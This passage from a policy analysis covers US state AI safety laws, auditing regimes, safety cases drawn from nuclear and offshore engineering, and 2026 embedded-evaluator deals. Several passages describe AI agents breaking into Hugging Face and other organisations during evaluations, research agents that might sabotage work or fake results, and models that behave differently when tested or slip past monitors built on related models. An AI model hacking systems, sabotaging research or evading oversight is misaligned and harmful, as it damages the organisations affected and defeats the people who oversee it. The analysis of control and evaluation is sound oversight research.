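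The framework came from company practice, chiefly the responsible scaling policies. Anthropic had also offered legislators a transparency proposal while they were debating the state bills. The justification came from the expert report. Ziosi and her co-authors trace the law's "trust but verify" approach to that report. They say companies design their own risk management because they have the expertise, and the state checks their claims. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the European code and later helped write Carnegie's guide to SB 53.

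SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A version from July 2025 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Developers now have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use them.

### New York and Illinois

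New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shrank in a similar way. An early version included third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a ban on deploying models whose risk was too high. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 includes none of these. It is close to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Both laws cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

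Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's law, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a Californian analysis that covers other states' bills, lists what the auditor must report, including any material departure from the law's requirements, the audit's methods, the auditor's conflicts of interest and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

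An Illinois auditor, like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, checks compliance and does not have to test the model. The Illinois audit is more relevant to severe risks, though, because the framework under review must address catastrophe. Caroli and Mehta worry that penalizing evaluators who fail in their duties could deter the small independent groups that do much of this work.

### SB 813 and the auditor registry

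California returned to verification in 2026 with two laws about the verifiers themselves. The older one, SB 813, began as an academic idea. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services. In April 2025 Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed an opt-in variant that would give participating companies protection from some lawsuits. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, Hadfield and Ball both endorsed it in his office's announcement, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Those endorsements are the main evidence linking the bill to their proposals, and its first version was much closer to Ball's design than to Hadfield's.

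Under that version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose certified model injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence against nearly any claim except one of intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving cars but put them on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages. The committee's analysts called this a ceiling on safety, whereas SB 1047 would have set a floor.

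They also noted that the sponsor, Fathom, counted itself among the few organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. On its *Open Letter* page, Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. This addresses one concern about independence, but a sponsor can still gain from a market that its own bill creates.

Consumer lawyers objected to the legal shield. Business groups objected to vague terms and to their exclusion from the certifying bodies. Over eighteen months both sides saw the parts they disliked disappear:

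- The near-immunity became a presumption of due care that an injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit is evidence that a court may consider but does not settle the case.
- A seven-member state commission on AI standards appeared and then vanished. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.
- The trade group TechNet had complained in 2025 that industry was underrepresented. The final law puts engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help the state to identify standards, alongside safety experts.

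The text that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a state credential for "independent verification organisations" but states that no developer has to hire one. The law therefore only prepares for third-party evaluation, one of the expert panel's main recommendations, although McNerney's office said in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it put the recommendation into effect. Hadfield and Clark's scheme depended on compulsion and Ball's on a legal reward, and the law contains neither, apart from the modest value of an audit in court.

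Its companion, AB 1405, has more force. From 2029, only auditors who have joined a state registry may carry out audits required for compliance with California's AI laws. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the previous twelve months was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. They must also turn down an audit if any financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. On an ordinary reading, such interests include a pending job offer, which Bak-Coleman had found missing from the evaluators' own checklist.

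OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them for creating a separate regime in California, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Business groups had earlier opposed compulsory audits, arguing that AI auditing barely existed as a profession. A registry and a credential will weaken that argument.

### Do only mild laws pass?

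CSIS concluded that the most demanding state bills failed and that laws close to industry practice passed. The record of individual provisions mostly supports this.

| Provision | Where legislators proposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Veto; absent from later state bills in the comparison |
| Duties for computing providers | SB 1047 | Veto; absent from later state bills in the comparison |
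| Ban on deploying models that are too risky | Early RAISE Act | Removed before signing |
| Yearly independent audit | SB 53, July 2025 version | Removed before the final vote |
| Yearly independent audit | SB 315 | Law, from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Law in all three states |

Of the six state bills that Caroli and Mehta compared, three became law, two were still pending, and one, SB 1047, was vetoed. A single veto is weak evidence of a pattern. The changes to the bills' provisions are better evidence, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act each lost their toughest requirements before they were signed, which is harder to attribute to chance.

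Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost and could miss smaller, more dangerous ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and adds a revenue test that excludes small developers. The bills differed far more in their requirements than in their criteria for selecting models, so CSIS's explanation fits his two decisions better than his own does.

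Illinois's SB 315 fits less well, because yearly compliance audits were not common practice and California had rejected them only months before. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that frontier models should have to be tested by qualified third parties and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Bills seem to pass when the largest developers can accept them, so "close to industry practice" may be the wrong description of what passes. Those developers accepted more in 2026 than in 2025. Trade associations had less influence, since SB 813 and AB 1405 passed despite their opposition. The version of SB 813 most generous to companies lost its legal shield at its first major hearing, so leniency did not guarantee success.

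Events since CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026 also complicate the finding. The analysis listed the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", as an idea that had lost support. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to speed up the two auditing laws by about a year. Mondaq reports that his order also contemplates a government-verified kill switch and verifiers stationed inside frontier companies. This is far from a statute, but Newsom was now asking for advice on a kill switch after having vetoed the idea.

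### Spreading good practice or fixing it in place

SB 53 is unlikely to reach the several companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul but had still not published one at the end of 2025. This weakens the optimistic view that these laws make every company do what careful ones already do. Using public estimates of computing power from May 2026, Caroli and Mehta found three models above SB 53's threshold, from OpenAI and xAI. The real number is probably higher because developers often keep such figures secret, but the developers most likely to have models above the threshold had all published policies already. The EU's lower threshold covers about fifteen more models.

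For companies that already had a framework, the law's main effect is that they must keep one, though they can rewrite it. The state should also learn things from incident reports and protected whistleblowers that a company would prefer to leave out of its own account.

On the pessimistic reading, legislators copied the standard of 2025 into law and made it difficult to raise. Caroli and Mehta suggest that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards its milder final version. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but legislators don't have to adopt them.

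Congress could strengthen the lock-in. The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord of September 2026. A bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year, which is more than any state requires. It would also bar states from regulating AI development for three years, so they could not raise the standard further during that time.

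The pessimistic reading fits SB 53 better, because the law lets developers set every threshold. The optimistic reading fits the European code, whose rules on elicitation and outside evaluators go further than several signatories' own published policies had. This may be because the code was voluntary. Its chairs could ask for more because companies that objected could decline to sign, as Meta did, whereas Wiener needed the governor to sign SB 53.

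Starting in 2028, auditors will compare developers' conduct with the developers' own frameworks under Illinois law. A company with a precise framework will have many ways to fail, but one that promises only to consider appropriate measures could pass every year. Its rivals might then make their own frameworks vaguer.

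## Risk assessment and safety cases, from nuclear and offshore engineering to AI

An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own framework without learning whether the developer's model is safe. Engineers in older hazardous industries developed two methods for assessing whether a system is safe. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and its evidence can include a probabilistic risk assessment. Both methods had been described in writing before accidents made them ordinary practice.

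### The Rasmussen study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of reactor accidents. It wanted to advise Congress on whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for them. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study. In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator that January, announced the final report. The report is known as WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report.

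Rasmussen's team used event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, then branches on whether each safety system works or fails. Suppose a small pipe in a reactor leaks about once in 100 years. The main emergency pump fails once in 100 times operators need it, and the backup fails once in 50.

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
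| Main pump fails, backup works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.000098 |
| Both pumps fail and the core overheats | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.000002 |

The core therefore overheats about once every 500,000 years. Engineers get the pump figures from the records of similar pumps, or from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failed pump to the broken parts that could have caused it.

The multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both run on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, the core overheats about once in 83,000 years, or six times as often. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single fault a common cause failure. An analyst who overlooks the shared supply will badly underestimate the risk, even if the arithmetic is correct.

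WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team also found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident regulators had focused on. The NRC emphasized more comforting figures in its press release. It said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than non-nuclear human activities.

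### What the regulator withdrew

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, and the NRC appointed a review group in July 1977. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired it, and the other six members came from universities, national laboratories, the electricity industry's research institute and the Environmental Protection Agency. The group reported in September 1978.

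Lewis's group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Data were often inadequate, and nobody could properly quantify common cause failures. The NRC had assured the public that it had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, but the group found that the staff had in some cases ignored or evaded convincing criticism. Rasmussen's report was also so unclear that critics struggled to follow its reasoning. Lewis said that its executive summary did not summarise the report and was written to assure the public that reactors were safe.

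The NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, conceded that the peer review had been inadequate, and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, because Lewis's group had praised event trees and fault trees as the best available tools where good data existed. Staff were allowed to use these methods to rank possible accidents or compare designs. They were not allowed to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any decision, or to estimate the absolute chance of a subsystem failing unless they had adequate data.

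Few people outside the NRC noticed what it had kept of WASH-1400. Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) appeared nine days later. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter described the withdrawal as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. Meanwhile, according to an NRC archive entry (2024), the NRC told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 but had accepted Lewis's report.

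On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by human error, the general kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked above the large pipe break. The team had not predicted this particular accident and had studied reactors of other designs, but its ranking proved more useful than the reassuring total.

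Official investigations of the accident recommended more use of probabilistic risk assessment. In 1988 the NRC asked the operator of every plant to search systematically for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and most used this method to do it. In August 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using the method more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, while keeping its existing engineering rules and its insistence on several layers of protection.

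That policy came twenty years after the final Rasmussen report. The accident gave the NRC a reason to use the method, but the agency still lacked the data, which took years of plant studies to collect. The first attempt also suffered because the agency had publicised the least reliable result. AI company staff would probably benefit from reading the Lewis report before announcing that a model's catastrophic risk is one in a million.

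### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen

British regulators asked operators for safety cases, which are broader than a calculation. The nuclear industry had used formal safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and onshore chemical plants had to produce something similar from the 1980s. Oil platforms did not have to do so until after the Piper Alpha fire.

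Occidental Petroleum operated the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines carrying gas from other platforms, and the escaping gas fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

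Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. The platform had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake, but staff often did not follow it. A government inspector had visited only weeks before the fire, and Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. His 106 recommendations included requiring a safety case for every installation and moving safety regulation from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive.

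Under the 1992 regulations, an operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and describe how it managed safety. It also had to show that workers could shelter and escape. The regulator decided whether to accept the safety case. The rules took effect in 1993, and from late 1995 nobody could legally run an existing platform without an accepted safety case.

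Cullen, a judge from outside the oil industry, specified what engineers had to demonstrate and let them decide how to demonstrate it. This probably made his report easier to put into practice than a detailed manual on building platforms would have been. Legal force also mattered, because an operator could not simply endorse the idea and carry on producing as before. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, although such accidents are rare and the industry changed in other ways at the same time.

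### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the Nimrod's safety case in the Nimrod Review, published in October 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss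 of the aircraft.

The ministry had adopted the method in writing, paid for the document and hired a checker, but the hazard remained. This is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, though worse than a policy that staff ignore, because the completed file gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning that the people who operate the equipment should do much of the work.

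### Safety cases reach AI

AI researchers began working seriously with safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divided a case into objectives, scope, argument and evidence. It urged developers and regulators to build the capacity to review cases, and warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

UK AISI made safety cases a research programme the same year. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for more capable future models, it used the institute's definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The wording comes almost unchanged from a Ministry of Defence safety standard. The ministry had a good definition but still had a bad safety case for its Nimrod aircraft.

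Companies also began to write the method into policy. In October 2024 Anthropic drew on it to design the internal reports in which staff justify their conclusions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind promised that any model that reached one of its danger thresholds would need an approved safety case before general release. The practice was still far from universal, and safety cases were not among the nine common elements that METR looked for in company policies that December.

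In 2025, Anthropic completed a real safety case on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman recounts that reviewers disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. His team had planned to use an approach from its earlier writing but found it "not that workable". Outside authors often don't discover such problems because they never have to finish a safety case. Anthropic then committed to similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

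### One case as claim, argument and evidence

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an example of such an argument. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which a second system of similar ability tries to expose flaws in its answers and a judge picks the winner. The main claim is that the agent will not act on its own in ways that lead to egregious harm, even though it could. Four smaller claims support this one, and the table gives the argument for each, with examples of evidence a reviewer might ask for.

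| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is good at debate | Training rewards winning, with safeguards against the agent holding back its best play | Results against strong opponents, and searches for strategies the agent avoided |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | An equally able opponent would expose a lie | Debates on questions with known answers |
| It will stay honest in use | Training continues after deployment | Regular checks on new tasks |
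| The setting can tolerate some errors | No single false result does great harm | Limits on the agent's permissions, and repeats of important experiments |

Setting the case out like this makes it easier to challenge. A critic who doubts that good debaters are honest can dispute that claim alone, which readers of WASH-1400 found hard to do. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on each claim. If a reviewer were 90% confident in each of the four claims, and the claims were independent, they could be only about 66% confident that all were true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The claim about honesty is probably the weakest, because a judge may not recognise a lie even after an opponent points it out. The document is a sketch, and it lists the further research that debate would need.

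### OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI proposed using the method earlier, before anyone considers releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI wrote that the documents would ideally amount to safety cases, an "aspirational north star", but acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

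The documents should cover three kinds of safeguard: training that does not reward bad behaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. For instance, developers should fix tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines do not cover use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

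The review procedure is the strongest part. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

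Rasmussen's staff could evade their critics, so having to answer a written dissent is an improvement, but its value depends on who writes the dissent. A junior employee whose manager wants the training run to start may find mostly minor flaws. The vetoes are limited in a similar way, because everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money when training stops.

By November, OpenAI required staff to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run, and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's new requirements, including safety cases, slow the release of models.

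The AI industry seems to have adopted safety cases faster than either of the older industries did, but its use of the term may have become less strict. In September OpenAI treated a safety case as something to build towards, and about six weeks later it had enough approved cases to cover its agent research. Staff may have worked very quickly, or the company may now use the term for more modest documents. Software can check that a job has an approved case attached, but not whether anyone thought hard about the hazards. A researcher facing a deadline will be tempted to reuse an old case, and the Nimrod file shows that this habit can be dangerous.

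### Arguing without failure rates

The main objection to applying these methods to AI is that engineers knew far more about their machines than AI developers know about their models. A pump manufacturer can collect failure records from thousands of similar pumps, and a reactor may keep the same basic design for decades. AI developers release new models every few months, so nobody has a long record of a new model's failures, and it may do things that no earlier model could.

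Testing can only partly replace that record. If a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without sabotage, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage is below about one in 1,000 tasks (the usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tasks). A company that gave the model a million tasks a day could still see up to 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

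Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model, unlike a pump, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Common cause failure is also a worse problem for AI than for pumps. Thousands of copies of a model share the same flaws, and if the developer monitors them with a closely related model, it may miss the behaviour it is supposed to catch. Multiplying the two failure rates, as in the simple event tree, would then greatly understate the risk.

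Supporters of AI safety cases can reply that much of their value never came from a numerical estimate of risk. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible and would only "ideally" want a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it still wants a clear argument that others can check. The history of WASH-1400 supports this view. The NRC disowned the report's overall risk estimate but kept its tree of possible accident sequences because it helped staff decide what to fix first. An AI developer can likewise learn that its monitor and its agent share a weakness without knowing how often either will fail.

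The reply is a convincing defence of writing the argument down, but a less convincing basis for approving a training run, because somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Without a number, a team can describe almost any remaining risk as "very low", and a reader cannot tell whether that means one in 100 or one in a million. It would help if the developer stated in advance what would make the case fail, for example by promising to stop if the monitor misses any of 200 planted acts of sabotage. This would still not give a probability of catastrophe.

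Length is a further difficulty. Anthropic expects a full safety case to run easily to hundreds of pages, while Haddon-Cave wanted short documents that the people doing the work could use. A reasonable compromise would be a brief argument that every engineer on the project reads, with the evidence in appendices for specialists. The brief argument would have to state the uncertainties as plainly as the conclusion, which WASH-1400's executive summary did not do.

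AI companies have so far adopted safety cases without a regulator who can reject them. OpenAI has arranged for outside assessors to examine some of its training and safeguards, "complementing our safety cases", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These assessors can criticise a weak case, but an offshore operator could not legally keep its platform running if the Health and Safety Executive refused its case. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to get a safety case accepted before it trains a model.

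## The incidents of 2026 and the call for embedded evaluators

No regulator can yet reject an AI developer's safety case, so outsiders can check a developer's work only if the developer lets them. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described what a thorough check would involve. Later that year, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made agreements with evaluators.

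### What outside authors had already proposed

The paper's first author is Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI. Its 48 authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. They propose audits in which an outside party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and judges the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

The auditors would be private companies or nonprofits, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the work. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. Several organisations could work together if none had all the necessary skills.

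Auditors might study a model's internals, training records and governance documents, find out how the company divides its computing power, and interview staff. The company could protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The amount of access would depend on the level of assurance. Suppose a developer says that before its staff can use any model, it tests whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. At the first level, AAL-1, the auditor could test one model but would mostly have to trust the company's account of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor would see more internal records and could check whether staff had really tested the other models. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1, the best of current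 practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

In July 2025, Tech Policy Press proposed a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The plan drew on the history of German boiler inspection, which a group of entrepreneurs set up after a fatal explosion in 1865. Its writers hoped that AI companies would act before their first disaster.

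### From the July incidents to the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported later disclosures, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

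Outside evaluators responded quickly. On 28 July, METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate such incidents and what access they might need. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

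On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators, with "employee-like access". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

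The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions on 18 September. The same day, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

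On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company would monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and designate an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

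### What the evaluators got

The companies soon began negotiating the terms of their promises. According to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express), Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

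Anthropic's talks had become more open by 8 October, and a week later the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

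Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their main tasks are:

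- Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of the company's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
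- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful but fall well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

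thezvi noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The programme may well satisfy the accord, which has almost no detail to violate. A vague later promise can thus give a company an easier standard to meet than a specific earlier one.

### The Forum's conditions beside the companies' terms

The table compares the Forum's conditions with what the companies have promised or put into effect, and with the accord.

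| | Forum's minimum | Anthropic | OpenAI | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or control by AI companies, and no other significant business with them | No equity or financial dependence; Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Company chooses the assessors and, in many cases, approves team members | "Independent", without a definition |
| Editorial control | Evaluators have full control | METR has it; new evaluators need approval | Assessors control their findings, subject to redaction | Not specified |
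| Access | Same as highly privileged employees, with private staff conversations | Close to this for METR, less for others | Selected models, records and staff for each task | Not specified |
| Payment | Never dependent on findings; funding safe after bad results | Pays Accenture directly; planned for METR to use its own money | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Not specified |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after limited redactions | METR publishes and can dispute redactions | Assessors publish after redactions, with further limits for some | Reports to a board committee |

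METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions. The Forum would withhold only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, while Anthropic also withholds legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the assessment requires them. This exception seems defensible, provided METR can tell readers when a refusal affected its conclusions.

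Accenture does badly on independence because it has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic's direct payment is less clearly a breach, since the Forum prohibits payment only if it depends on the findings. But an evaluator that hopes to renew its contract has some reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed, so the Forum also wants funding that would continue after an unfavorable report. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which is close to the July 2025 plan.

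OpenAI's terms differ most from the Forum's on conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored a safety alert for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the alert records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what evidence about its own conduct Apollo can publish.

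Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

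The accord says so little about outside evaluation that both companies' arrangements could satisfy it. It does have the external evaluators report to a board committee, because a safety team could otherwise hide a bad result. The Forum goes further and asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with the board.

### Evidence and bargaining power

An evaluator can have excellent access and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the difficulty. The researchers had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

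More time should help. Three people on site for six days can do at most 18 working days of investigation, while Apollo's six people could do about 500 in four months if they worked full time. But a longer investigation would still miss problems outside its scope, and none of OpenAI's four projects covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. The check is also central to the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because it requires an auditor to examine the whole organisation.

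The evaluators have little power to insist on a better question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms to accept. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

METR's experience supports him. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it does not need a developer's money. Anthropic gave it broad access, while OpenAI gave it access to a single training run and acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Since the same evaluator got such different terms, the companies' willingness seems to have mattered more than METR's money or reputation.

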